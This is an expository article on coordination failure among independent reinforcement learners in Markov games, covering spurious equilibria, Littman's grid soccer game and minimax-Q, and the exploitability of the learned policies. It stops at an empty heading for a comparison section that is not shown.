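# Coordination failure among independent learners: Markov games, spurious equilibria and Littman's soccer game

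## Markov games and independent learners

Independent learners are reinforcement learning programs that share an environment, but each learns as if it were alone there. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. It has strong theoretical guarantees for a single learner in a fixed environment, but most of them no longer hold when a second learner is added. Two robots learning to carry a load together can settle on a clumsy method and keep using it indefinitely. Two programs that practise a game against each other can stop improving while each still has a weakness that a new opponent would soon find.

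Researchers have studied these failures since the early 1990s, mostly in games small enough to write out in full. In 1994, Michael Littman published one such game, a two-player soccer match on a four-by-five grid. One player's goal is the other's loss, so researchers can use the game to study policies that an opponent exploits, but not failures to cooperate. Studying those failures requires games in which all players receive the same reward.

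### A single learner

The usual model of a single learner, or agent, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. At each step the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. It then receives the reward R(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives each action a probability in every state. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state.

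The agent's aim is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. As Littman (1994) notes in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, one can also read γ as the probability that the game goes on after the current move. Write V(s) for the largest expected sum from state s, and Q(s, a) for the expected sum when the agent takes action a in s and acts optimally from then on. Then

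Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), and V(s) = max_a Q(s, a).

An agent that knows Q can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Every MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates Q without knowing T or R. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes one entry:

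Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the entry rises to 5.5. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks slowly enough. The proof also requires T and R to stay fixed, which is easy to overlook when there is only one learner.

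### Several agents

A Markov game extends the MDP to n agents who act at the same time. It consists of

- the agents 1, …, n;
- a finite set of states S;
- for each agent i, a finite set of actions A_i;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), where a = (a_1, …, a_n) is now the joint action, one action from each agent;
- for each agent i, a reward function R_i(s, a), which also depends on the joint action.

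In a Markov game, all agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent then receives its own reward, and the game moves to the next state. A Markov game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated matrix game, such as rock-paper-scissors played over many rounds.

Shapley (1953) introduced Markov games in *Stochastic Games*, and game theorists still call them stochastic games. In Shapley's version, play ends with probability 1, much as it does if the discount factor is read as the probability of continuing. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman's 1994 paper brought it to reinforcement learning under the name "Markov game", which Littman regrets in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs,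 but Shapley's model came before MDPs, which date from 1957, so MDPs are better described as a restriction of Markov games.

A joint policy π = (π_1, …, π_n) gives each agent a policy. Its value V_i(s, π) is agent i's expected discounted sum of rewards from state s when all agents follow π. Because this value depends on every agent's policy, we can't tell whether one agent's policy maximises its return without knowing the others' policies. "Each agent maximises its own return" is therefore not yet a well-posed problem. Stefano Albrecht complains in the blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* that papers often define the problem only this way.

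Game theory's usual solution is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others. A best response for agent i is a policy that gives i the highest value when the other agents' policies are held fixed, so in an equilibrium no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Some games have only equilibria in which the agents randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice loses to an opponent who notices, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each action with probability one third. Every finite discounted Markov game has an equilibrium. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Shapley with the proof for two players with opposed rewards and Fink with the extension to many players and arbitrary rewards.

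A joint policy can be an equilibrium and still be Pareto-dominated, meaning that another joint policy is at least as good for every agent in every state and strictly better for some agent in some state. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) use in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the only equilibrium gives each player −3, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

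Markov games fall into classes according to how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, all agents have the same reward function. In a zero-sum game, there are two agents and R_2 = −R_1. General-sum games have no restriction on rewards, so they include games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is neither common-payoff nor zero-sum. Littman's soccer game is zero-sum, and Littman wrote in 1994 that this choice simplifies the mathematics but rules out the study of cooperation.

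### Why common-payoff and zero-sum games fail differently

In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. If a single controller chose every agent's action, the game would be an MDP whose actions are joint actions, so some deterministic policy would be best from every state. That policy assigns one joint action to each state, so each agent can carry out its own part without consulting the others. If one agent deviates, the result is another policy that the controller could have used, so its value cannot be higher. Since every agent receives the same value, the deviating agent gains nothing.

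In a common-payoff game, a joint strategy with the highest possible payoff is a Nash equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this point to Marschak and Radner (1972) and calls it obvious. The converse is false, because such a game can also have equilibria that are worse for everyone. In the climbing game, for example, the best equilibrium gives each player 11, but another gives each player 7.

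In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, and one can exchange their parts. Write u(x, y) for player 1's value when player 1 uses policy x and player 2 uses y, from any fixed starting state; player 2 gets −u(x, y). Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) both be equilibria. Player 1 cannot gain by leaving (x, y), and player 2 cannot lower u by leaving it, so

u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′).

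The same reasoning at (x′, y′) gives

u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y).

Chaining the inequalities gives u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y), so all four values are equal.

The mixed pair (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Player 1 can get at most u(x′, y′) against y′, and player 2 can push u no lower than u(x, y) against x. Both values equal u(x, y′), so neither player can gain by deviating. If two soccer players have each learned their half of an equilibrium, they therefore don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

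Agents that share a payoff can fail to coordinate even when each plays its part of an equilibrium. For example, two agents might play a one-state game in which each chooses A or B, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, but if one agent plays A and the other plays B, both receive 0. If each agent tosses a fair coin to choose, they average 5. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither action is better than the other against a partner who is equally likely to choose A or B.

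### Independent learners and joint-action learners

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the distinction, still used in the field, between independent learners and joint-action learners. An independent learner applies ordinary Q-learning and ignores the other agents. A joint-action learner observes the others' actions and learns values for joint actions. It must also estimate what the others are likely to do, because the value of its own action depends on theirs.

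In a Markov game the independent learner i keeps a table Q_i(s, a_i), with entries for its own actions only. When it takes a_i in state s, receives r_i and arrives in s′, it makes the update

Q_i(s, a_i) ← Q_i(s, a_i) + α [ r_i + γ max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a_i) ].

Apart from the subscripts, this is the single-agent rule. The others' actions affect r_i and s′, but the table doesn't record those actions. In rock-paper-scissors, rock earns +1 against scissors and −1 against paper. A joint-action learner stores those two results separately, while an independent learner that faces scissors and paper with equal frequency ends up with a single entry near 0 for rock.

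In exchange, each independent learner's table is small. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the example of 7 agents with 6 actions each.

| | Entries per state |
|---|---|
| One independent learner | 6 |
| All seven independent learners together | 42 |
| One table over joint actions | 6⁷ = 279,936 |

When the agents' rewards differ, each of the seven agents must keep its own joint-action table, for a total of nearly two million entries per state. An independent learner also needs less information, since it never has to see what the others did. Matignon and colleagues, who are interested in robots, doubt that a robot can usually recognise its team-mates' actions reliably.

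The small table can also speed up learning. Albrecht and colleagues put two agents on an 11-by-11 grid with two items to collect, one of which neither agent could lift alone. They compared independent Q-learning with a central learner that chose both agents' actions from one table. Over 50 runs, the independent learners improved sooner because each had 6 actions to try in each state, while the central learner had 36. Both methods learned the optimal joint policy, which takes 13 steps. So independent learning does not always fail, and when it does, the cause must be the particular game or the way the agents explore and update.

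### Fixed partners and learning partners

Suppose first that every agent except i keeps its policy fixed. Write b for the joint action of the others and π_−i(s, b) for the probability that they choose it in state s, which is the product of their separate probabilities. From agent i's side the chance of moving to s′ after action a_i is

T_i(s, a_i, s′) = Σ_b π_−i(s, b) T(s, (a_i, b), s′),

and the expected reward is

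R_i(s, a_i) = Σ_b π_−i(s, b) R_i(s, (a_i, b)).

Neither quantity depends on time or on earlier play, so agent i faces an ordinary MDP in which the other agents are part of the environment's randomness. The convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies, and agent i learns a best response to its fixed partners. For the same reason, we can test whether a set of policies is an equilibrium by solving one MDP per agent, with the others' policies fixed, to see whether any agent could do better.

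When the partners learn too, π_−i changes over time, and T_i and R_i change with it. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The game Stag Hunt shows how much it can matter. Two hunters each choose to go after a stag or a hare. A stag takes both of them, and a hare takes only one. With the payoffs in Albrecht and colleagues' textbook, the row player's first, the game is

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
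| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the partner goes for the stag with probability p, Stag is worth 4p on average and Hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is the better choice only when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.9, Stag earns 3.6 and Hare earns 2.9. If the partner is still learning and p falls to 0.5, Stag earns 2.0 and Hare earns 2.5. The rules of the game haven't changed, but the agent's estimates are now out of date and its best action is Hare. The agent reacts by hunting stags less often, which lowers the value of Stag for the partner.

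A single Q-learner updates its estimates toward targets that depend on those same changing estimates, but T and R are fixed, so the estimates eventually become accurate. Among independent learners, T_i and R_i also change in response to agent i's own past behaviour, because its partners have been learning from it. Agent i's process then depends on the history of play as well as the current state, so it is not Markov.

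This removes the guarantee of convergence, but Claus and Boutilier observe that Q-learning can still work if every agent's strategy eventually settles. However, the agents can settle on poor strategies. Littman warned in 1994 that two Q-learners training together are prone to "locking up", meaning that both stop learning too early at a mutual local maximum.

### Two kinds of spurious equilibrium

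The word "spurious" describes a bad place to settle in several literatures, but its meaning differs among them. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) study zero-sum games in which each player adjusts the parameters of a smooth function by small steps in whichever direction currently helps. Their spurious equilibria are points where the steps shrink to nothing even though the players are not at the game's minimax solution. The shape of the functions causes these equilibria, and players can end up at them from a range of starting points, not just a few exceptional ones.

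*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) uses "spurious equilibrium" for an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than some small ε, that is not also an exact one. This usage concerns the accuracy of an estimate, and a learning process need not ever stop at such an equilibrium. Researchers in cooperative learning have been most concerned with true equilibria that have poor payoffs. *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (2023) calls these Pareto-dominated Nash equilibria and describes them as a well-known cause of coordination failure.

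A spurious equilibrium, broadly defined, is a joint policy where learning stops even though the policy is not a good solution. There are two kinds, with different causes and remedies.

An **inferior equilibrium** is a true Nash equilibrium that is worse for every agent than another equilibrium of the same game. For example, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to go for hares and get 2 each, but it is also an equilibrium for both to go for the stag and get 4 each.

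A **false equilibrium** is a resting point of the learning process that is not a Nash equilibrium of the game. For example, suppose two Q-learners that have stopped exploring play rock-paper-scissors, and early play has left each with an estimate of 0 for rock and −0.5 each for paper and scissors. Both choose rock, and every tie gives a reward of 0, which confirms their estimate for rock. They therefore keep choosing rock forever, and neither learns that paper would win.

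The distance between a spurious equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium depends on the learning rule. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) reports that one family of rules can converge to fixed points arbitrarily far from any Nash equilibrium when its memory is very short. In two-player games with two actions each, the fixed points are very close to Nash equilibria if the memory is long enough.

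A zero-sum game cannot have an inferior equilibrium, one that is worse for both players than another equilibrium, because whatever is worse for one player is better for the other. If two soccer learners get stuck at a bad joint policy, it is a false equilibrium, and a best-responding opponent will expose it. In a common-payoff game, both inferior and false equilibria can occur, but the best-response test detects only the false ones. Two hunters who both chase hares pass the test because neither can do better by switching alone, even though both would do better by hunting a stag together.

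Even for false equilibria, the full test often takes too much computation when the policies are neural networks, so researchers use a local version. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) took pairs of trained models, made 10,000 small random changes to each model's parameters, and counted how many of the changed models did better against the unchanged partner. In all but one of the successful runs, none of them did better. Before the final stage of training, close to half of the changes helped. This check only finds improvements close to the current policy, so a model can pass it even if a quite different policy would do better against its partner.

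## Littman's soccer game and the minimax-Q experiment

Littman's soccer game is small enough for the full best-response test, which freezes one player's policy, trains an opponent against it, and measures how often the opponent wins. In 1994 Littman ran this test on four learned policies, two from ordinary Q-learning and two from minimax-Q, a rule he introduced in the same paper. A minimax-Q learner observes the opponent's actions and plans for the one that would be worst for it.

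### The rules

Two players, A and B, stand on different squares of a grid with four rows and five columns, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both players choose at the same time to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still. The moves then take effect in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the other player ends up with the ball.

Player A scores by carrying the ball into the goal at the left end, and B scores at the right end. The scorer gains one point and the other player loses one. Both players then return to their starting squares, and the ball goes to one of them at random. The discount factor is 0.9, so a goal ten moves away is worth about 0.35 points now.

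A defender gains nothing by charging at the attacker, because the attacker is then the stationary player and keeps the ball. Lagoudakis and Parr (2002) point out in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the defender can steal the ball only by being in the square the attacker tries to enter.

Player A can be on any of 20 squares and B on any of the other 19, and either can have the ball, so there are 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. A Q-learner keeps five entries per state, one for each of its own actions, while a minimax-Q learner keeps 25, one for each pair of actions. The tables grow quickly with the size of the pitch, as can be seen by doing the same count for the square pitches that Lagoudakis and Parr used.

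| Pitch | States | Q-learning entries | Minimax-Q entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 480 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| 4 × 5 (Littman) | 760 | 3,800 | 19,000 |
| 8 × 8 | 8,064 | 40,320 | 201,600 |
| 40 × 40 | 5,116,800 | 25,584,000 | 127,920,000 |

Littman trained each learner for one million steps. If the updates were spread evenly, each entry in the Q-learning table would get about 263 and each entry in the minimax-Q table about 53.

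### Why a predictable attacker fails

A defender who has learned a deterministic attacker's policy knows which square the attacker will enter next and only has to stand there. Littman describes a position where player A has the ball and must choose at random between moving south and standing still. If A always makes the same choice there, a good defender can block A forever. Randomness matters because the players move simultaneously. In games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, some deterministic policy does at least as well as the best random one.

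A simplified version of the position shows how much randomness is worth. Suppose the attacker can go round the defender on the north side or the south side, and the defender guesses which. If the guess is wrong, the attacker gets through to a position worth w, a positive number that already includes the discount. If the guess is right, both players are back where they started one step later, which is worth 0.9v, where v is the value of the present position. The attacker's payoffs are

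| | Defender guesses north | Defender guesses south |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker goes north** | 0.9v | w |
| **Attacker goes south** | w | 0.9v |

If the attacker tosses a fair coin, either guess by the defender is right half the time, so v = (w + 0.9v)/2. Solving for v gives w/1.1, or about 0.91w. If the attacker always goes north, the defender always guesses north. Then v = 0.9v, which is possible only if v = 0.

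Between these extremes, suppose the attacker goes north with probability p of at least one half. The defender's best reply is to guess north every time, so v = 0.9pv + (1 − p)w, which gives v = (1 − p)w/(1 − 0.9p).

| Probability of going north | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91w |
| 0.7 | 0.81w |
| 0.9 | 0.53w |
| 0.99 | 0.09w |
| 1 | 0 |

An attacker who goes north nine times out of ten still gets more than half of w, because a blocked attacker can try again and each delay reduces the value by only a tenth. The attack is worth nothing only if it is completely predictable.

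The simplification leaves out two features of the real game. First, the players' moves are carried out in random order, so if the defender is not yet in the contested square, a right guess works only half the time, because the attacker may get there first. Second, an attacker who runs into the defender loses the ball, which is worse than trying again. If that leaves the attacker in a position worth −c, the coin toss is worth (w − c)/2.

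### Minimax-Q

A Q-learner that always takes its highest-valued action cannot play this mixture, because even if it learns that north and south are equally good, it will still pick one rather than randomise between them. Minimax-Q instead chooses actions from a policy π(s, ·) that can randomise. It also keeps a value Q(s, a, o) for each state s, own action a and opponent's action o, and a state value V(s). At the start, every Q and V is 1, every action has probability one fifth, and the learning rate α is 1.

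1. With probability 0.2 the agent explores, choosing one of its five actions at random. Otherwise it draws an action a from π(s, ·).
2. It observes the opponent's action o, its own reward r and the next state s′.
3. It updates one entry: Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].
4. It treats the 25 entries for s as a matrix game and solves it. The solution becomes the new π(s, ·), and the value of the matrix game becomes the new V(s).
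5. It multiplies α by a number slightly below 1.

Step 4 finds the policy whose worst case is best:

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a, o).

This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which one maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program chooses π(s, ·) and a number v so that v is as large as possible, subject to

- Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for each of the opponent's five actions o;
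- Σ_a π(s, a) = 1, and no π(s, a) is negative.

So v is a payoff the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Uther and Veloso (2003) work through a small example in which the agent has two actions and the opponent has three.

| | Agent plays a₁ | Agent plays a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays o₁** | 500 | 175 |
| **Opponent plays o₂** | 150 | 450 |
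| **Opponent plays o₃** | 375 | 200 |

Let p be the probability that the agent plays a₁. The agent then expects 175 + 325p against o₁, 450 − 300p against o₂ and 200 + 175p against o₃. The smallest of these three values is largest at p ≈ 0.53, where the values against o₂ and o₃ are equal and the agent expects at least about 292 whatever the opponent does.

The minimax strategy guarantees a minimum payoff, but it can earn less than the best response to a particular opponent. Uther and Veloso also suppose that the opponent plays the three actions 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Against that opponent a₁ earns 332.5 on average and a₂ earns 270, so the agent should always play a₁. The minimax mixture earns only about 303. But an agent that always plays a₁ gets 150 if the opponent switches to o₂. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes more generally that minimax-Q keeps to its equilibrium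 strategy even when the opponent has weaknesses to exploit.

Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out sufficient conditions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learner must try every combination of state, action and opponent's action infinitely often, and the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Littman's experiment does not meet the condition on the sum of the rates, so the theorem does not cover it. He multiplied the learning rate α by 0.9999954 at every step, so that it reached 0.01 after a million steps, and the rates add up to only about 217,000 however long training continues.

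Minimax-Q is also slow to run because it solves a linear program at every step. Littman's million steps therefore required a million linear programs, though Lagoudakis and Parr doubt that so many steps were needed. Frénay and Saerens (2008), in *QL2, a Simple Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replaced the linear program with a few arithmetic operations that shift the action probabilities towards a better worst-case outcome. In their experiments, this rule learned about as fast as minimax-Q and played equally well.

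### Four policies and three tests

Littman trained four policies, each named for its learning rule and training opponent. MR and MM used minimax-Q, and QR and QQ used Q-learning. MR and QR trained against a player that moved at random, while MM and QQ trained in self-play, against a second learner of the same kind. The two learners that produced QQ were independent learners. The settings were otherwise the same for all four: one million steps, exploration 0.2, and a learning rate falling from 1 to 0.01.

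Littman then froze the policies and had each play for 100,000 steps against each test opponent. To imitate the discount factor, every step had a one-in-ten chance of ending the game as a draw. The opponents were

- the random player;
- a hand-built deterministic player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, which won 99.5% of its own games against the random player;
- a challenger, a new Q-learner that had trained against that one frozen policy.

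Because the frozen policy never changes, Q-learning moves the challenger towards a best response.

The percentages below are the share of completed games that each policy won, followed by the number of completed games. Draws do not count as completed. At one draw every ten steps, there would be about 10,000 draws, far more than some of the totals here.

| Opponent | MR | MM | QR | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
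| Random player | 99.3% of 6,500 | 99.3% of 7,200 | 99.4% of 11,300 | 99.5% of 8,600 |
| Hand-built player | 48.1% of 4,300 | 53.7% of 5,300 | 26.1% of 14,300 | 76.3% of 3,300 |
| Own challenger | 35.0% of 4,300 | 37.5% of 4,400 | 0.0% of 5,500 | 0.0% of 1,200 |

All four policies beat the random player more than 99% of the time. They differed clearly only in speed. QR, which had trained against this opponent, finished the most games.

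QQ won 76.3% of its games against the hand-built player, while the two minimax-Q policies roughly broke even. After the first two tests, QQ looked like the strongest of the four policies, but it never scored against its own trained challenger in 1,200 completed games.

Littman attributes QQ's success against the hand-built player to luck. Inspection showed that QQ had a defence that suited that opponent, while QR had settled on a strategy that did not. A slightly different hand-built player could have reversed the results. Littman calls QQ's defence perfect against this opponent, which seems too strong, since QQ still lost almost a quarter of the completed games.

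The challengers beat the Q-learned policies so thoroughly mainly because Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and a defender can learn to block any deterministic attack in this game. Later learning rules such as WoLF-PHC let an independent learner randomise.

The minimax-Q policies also fell short of minimax play. The rules treat both players alike and chance decides who has the ball after each goal, so a true minimax policy wins at least half of its completed games on average against any opponent. MM won 37.5% and MR 35.0%. Littman calls MM beatable "but only barely so" and concludes that MR needed more than a million steps. The hand-built test also suggests that training was incomplete. Once minimax-Q has converged, its policy should not depend on its training opponent, yet MM did somewhat better than MR in both tests. Littman suggests that a strong training opponent leads the learner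 to the most important states.

The percentages also hide something about QQ. Its challenger won every completed game, but there were few of them, because QQ's defence usually held until the game was drawn. Goal difference gives another view. Calculated from the rounded figures in the table, the loss to the challenger over 100,000 steps was roughly

| | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Difference |
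|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1,500 | 2,800 | −1,300 |
| MM | 1,650 | 2,750 | −1,100 |
| QR | 0 | 5,500 | −5,500 |
| QQ | 0 | 1,200 | −1,200 |

By this measure QQ was about as exploitable as the two minimax-Q policies, and only QR was much worse. Goal difference is closer than win percentage to what the learners were trained to maximise, so the contrast between 37.5% and 0.0% overstates how much safer MM was. Even so, QQ had no working attack against an opponent trained against it.

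Frénay and Saerens repeated the comparison with somewhat different rules and a different measure. Their test opponent was a minimax-Q player that had trained for a million steps against a random player. They averaged the result over 1,000 games, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and repeated the experiment ten times. Minimax-Q scored about 0, as expected. Q-learning scored about −0.2 after training against a random player and about −0.1 after self-play. A fourth method, which used the minimax criterion but allowed only deterministic policies, scored about −0.08. The order agrees with Littman's, but the gaps are small because the test opponent did not adapt. An opponent playing a fixed equilibrium strategy gains from outright mistakes, but it does not learn to exploit a deterministic attacker's habits as a challenger does.

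### What a challenger measures

Researchers now usually report exploitability. Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, define it for a pair of policies as the sum of what each player could earn by best-responding to the other. With u(x, y) again standing for player 1's value when the players use policies x and y, it is

max_x′ u(x′, y) − min_y′ u(x, y′).

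Exploitability is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. If both players always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, either could earn 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 2. Some researchers divide by the number of players, which would make it 1, so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale.

Littman's challenger estimates one half of this quantity, the part that concerns the frozen policy. The estimate can be too low but not too high, because the challenger may not have found the best response. MM's 37.5% may therefore overstate how strong its policy is.

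Tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that happen to exploit those opponents' flaws. QQ's win over the hand-built player is an early example. In small games, one can avoid this problem by computing the best response exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programs.

In larger games, a trained opponent is still the usual substitute. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural-network version of Q-learning against the frozen policy, smooths its score over neighbouring games, and reports the highest smoothed score as the approximate exploitability. To check the method, it also trains the network against known equilibrium strategies, and the measured exploitability is very close to zero. This shows that the network does not play badly, but it is weaker evidence that the network would find a well-hidden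 flaw in a policy, since many policies break even against an equilibrium strategy.

### Littman's later assessment

In a retrospective on the 1994 paper, Littman discusses three criticisms of the experiment. One is that learning stopped before the policies were tested. An agent that keeps learning may not need to randomise, because it can adapt if it starts to favour one action and the opponent exploits this.

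Uther and Veloso tested the idea on their own soccer game. They had each pair of algorithms play 100,000 games, with both sides learning throughout, and repeated this 20 times. Q-learning beat minimax-Q clearly in the first 50,000 games and by a smaller margin in the second 50,000. They attribute this to continued updates, which keep changing the Q-learner's preferred action so that over many games its choices come close to the optimal mixture. They accept that an explicit mixture is safer if learning stops, which is the case Littman tested.

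Littman calls the separation between training and testing awkward but defends it, arguing that researchers can reasonably want a learning algorithm to produce a policy that is still good once learning has ended, as they expect in most of machine learning. In 1994 Littman had also warned that an opponent can teach a bad policy to an agent that always adapts, then exploit that policy.

Another criticism is that minimax-Q needs data on every reply the opponent could make in every state, but it controls only its own actions. An opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to help it explore, so the learner may encounter only a small part of the game in training and then play very badly in the test. In Littman's runs the opponents either moved at random or explored a fifth of the time, which eased the problem.

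Uther and Veloso's tables started at 0, so minimax-Q treated every opponent reply it had not yet seen as a successful block. After scoring a goal, the learner gave the winning position no credit until it had seen each of the opponent's possible actions fail to stop the goal. Uther and Veloso called the algorithm almost useless without a correction, which gave each untested entry the lowest value seen so far for the same learner action. Littman's tables started at 1, the value of an immediate goal. This avoids the problem but creates the opposite one, because the learner treats unseen replies as harmless and has no reason to guard against them.

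Littman now prefers the approach of R-Max, a later algorithm that estimates a model of the game and gives the largest possible reward to rarely visited states so that the learner explores them. Its guarantee limits the number of poor moves over the learner's whole life, with no separate test phase.

The remaining criticism is that play on the rectangular grid stays in the middle. Littman recalls that William Uther proposed a hexagonal grid for this reason. Lagoudakis and Parr also noticed that good players who start in the rows between the two goals never leave those rows. If each goal covers the two middle rows, those rows contain ten squares, and players who stay in them visit at most 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 of the 760 states.

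### Versions of the game

Later researchers changed the rules, often without renaming the game. In Uther and Veloso's hexagonal version, players can move in six directions but cannot stand still. The ball starts loose on the pitch. If both players try to enter the same cell, chance decides which one succeeds, and that player also gets the ball if either of them had it.

Lagoudakis and Parr start the players at random squares in the end columns, so that play uses more of the pitch, and end the game at the first goal. Abe and Kaneko keep the 4 × 5 pitch and a fixed start, but also end the game at the first goal.

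Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, use a 2 × 4 pitch whose end columns are goals, which leaves the players a 2 × 2 area. Each player can be on any of four squares and either can have the ball, so there are at most 32 states in play. Unlike in Littman's game, a defender steals the ball by moving onto the attacker's square. A goal is worth 100 points.

*Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) starts both players at random squares and reports versions with 49 and 121 states. Those may be numbers of squares, since counting positions and possession, as above, always gives an even number. Its main result is a fall in training loss, from 0.14 to 0.026 in the smaller version. The loss measures how well a neural network fits its own learning targets, not how well the resulting policy would do against a best-responding opponent.

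| Version | Pitch | Start | After a goal | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littman | 4 × 5 | Fixed squares, random possession | Players reset, play goes on | 0.9 |
| Lagoudakis and Parr | 4 × 4, 8 × 8, 40 × 40 | Random squares in the end columns | Game ends | 0.9 on the smallest, 0.8 on the others |
| Frénay and Saerens | 5 × 4 | Random squares in the end columns | Game ends | Not stated; 1% chance of a draw per step |
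| Kash and colleagues | 2 × 4 | Random squares and possession | Game ends | 0.9 |
| *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* | 49 or 121 "states" | Random squares and possession | Game ends | 0.95 |

These differences affect the results. A goal ten moves away is worth 0.11 at a discount factor of 0.8, 0.35 at 0.9 and 0.60 at 0.95, so a slow attack that is worthwhile in one version may not be in another. If nobody scored, Littman's test games ended in a draw after ten steps on average, and Frénay and Saerens's after a hundred, which gives a slow attacker far more time. An average return of −0.1 in one version therefore cannot be compared with a win rate of 37.5% in another, and versions with teams of players differ even more.

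## Why independent learners do not settle in the soccer game

QQ, the policy that Littman got by training two Q-learners against each other, never scored against its challenger. Its training partner had a million steps to find the weakness that the challenger exploited, yet the weakness remained. The likely explanation is that whenever one learner exploited a habit, the other replaced it with a new one that could also be exploited.

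### The cycle in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins are the same and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher has the opposite payoffs. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2.

No deterministic pair of choices is stable. If both show heads, the mismatcher gains by switching to tails. The matcher then gains by switching to tails, the mismatcher by going back to heads, and the matcher by following, which returns them both to heads.

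The table below shows two Q-learners going around this loop. Each has one entry for heads and one for tails, always plays the action with the higher entry, and then moves that entry halfway towards the payoff it received. Both start with 0 for heads and −0.2 for tails.

| Round | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Matcher's entries (heads, tails) | Mismatcher's entries (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
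| 1 | Heads | Heads | 0.50, −0.20 | −0.50, −0.20 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | −0.25, −0.20 | −0.50, 0.40 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | −0.25, 0.40 | −0.50, −0.30 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | −0.25, 0.70 | −0.50, −0.65 |
| 5 | Tails | Heads | −0.25, −0.15 | 0.25, −0.65 |
| 6 | Tails | Heads | −0.25, −0.58 | 0.63, −0.65 |
| 7 | Heads | Heads | 0.38, −0.58 | −0.19, −0.65 |

Each player's Q-table entries reflect how the opponent played a few rounds earlier. By the time a player has learned the best response to the opponent's habit, the success of that response has led the opponent to change the habit.

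An attacker trying to get round a defender in soccer is in much the same situation, with the defender as the matcher. Soccer also has many states, and a cycle in one of them disturbs the others. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, points out that a learner uses the value of the next state as its target, so when that value rises and falls, the targets for the states before it change too. If the credit for a good decision takes too long to reach earlier states, the value may have fallen again by then, and the credit is lost.

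### Greenwald and Hall's comparison

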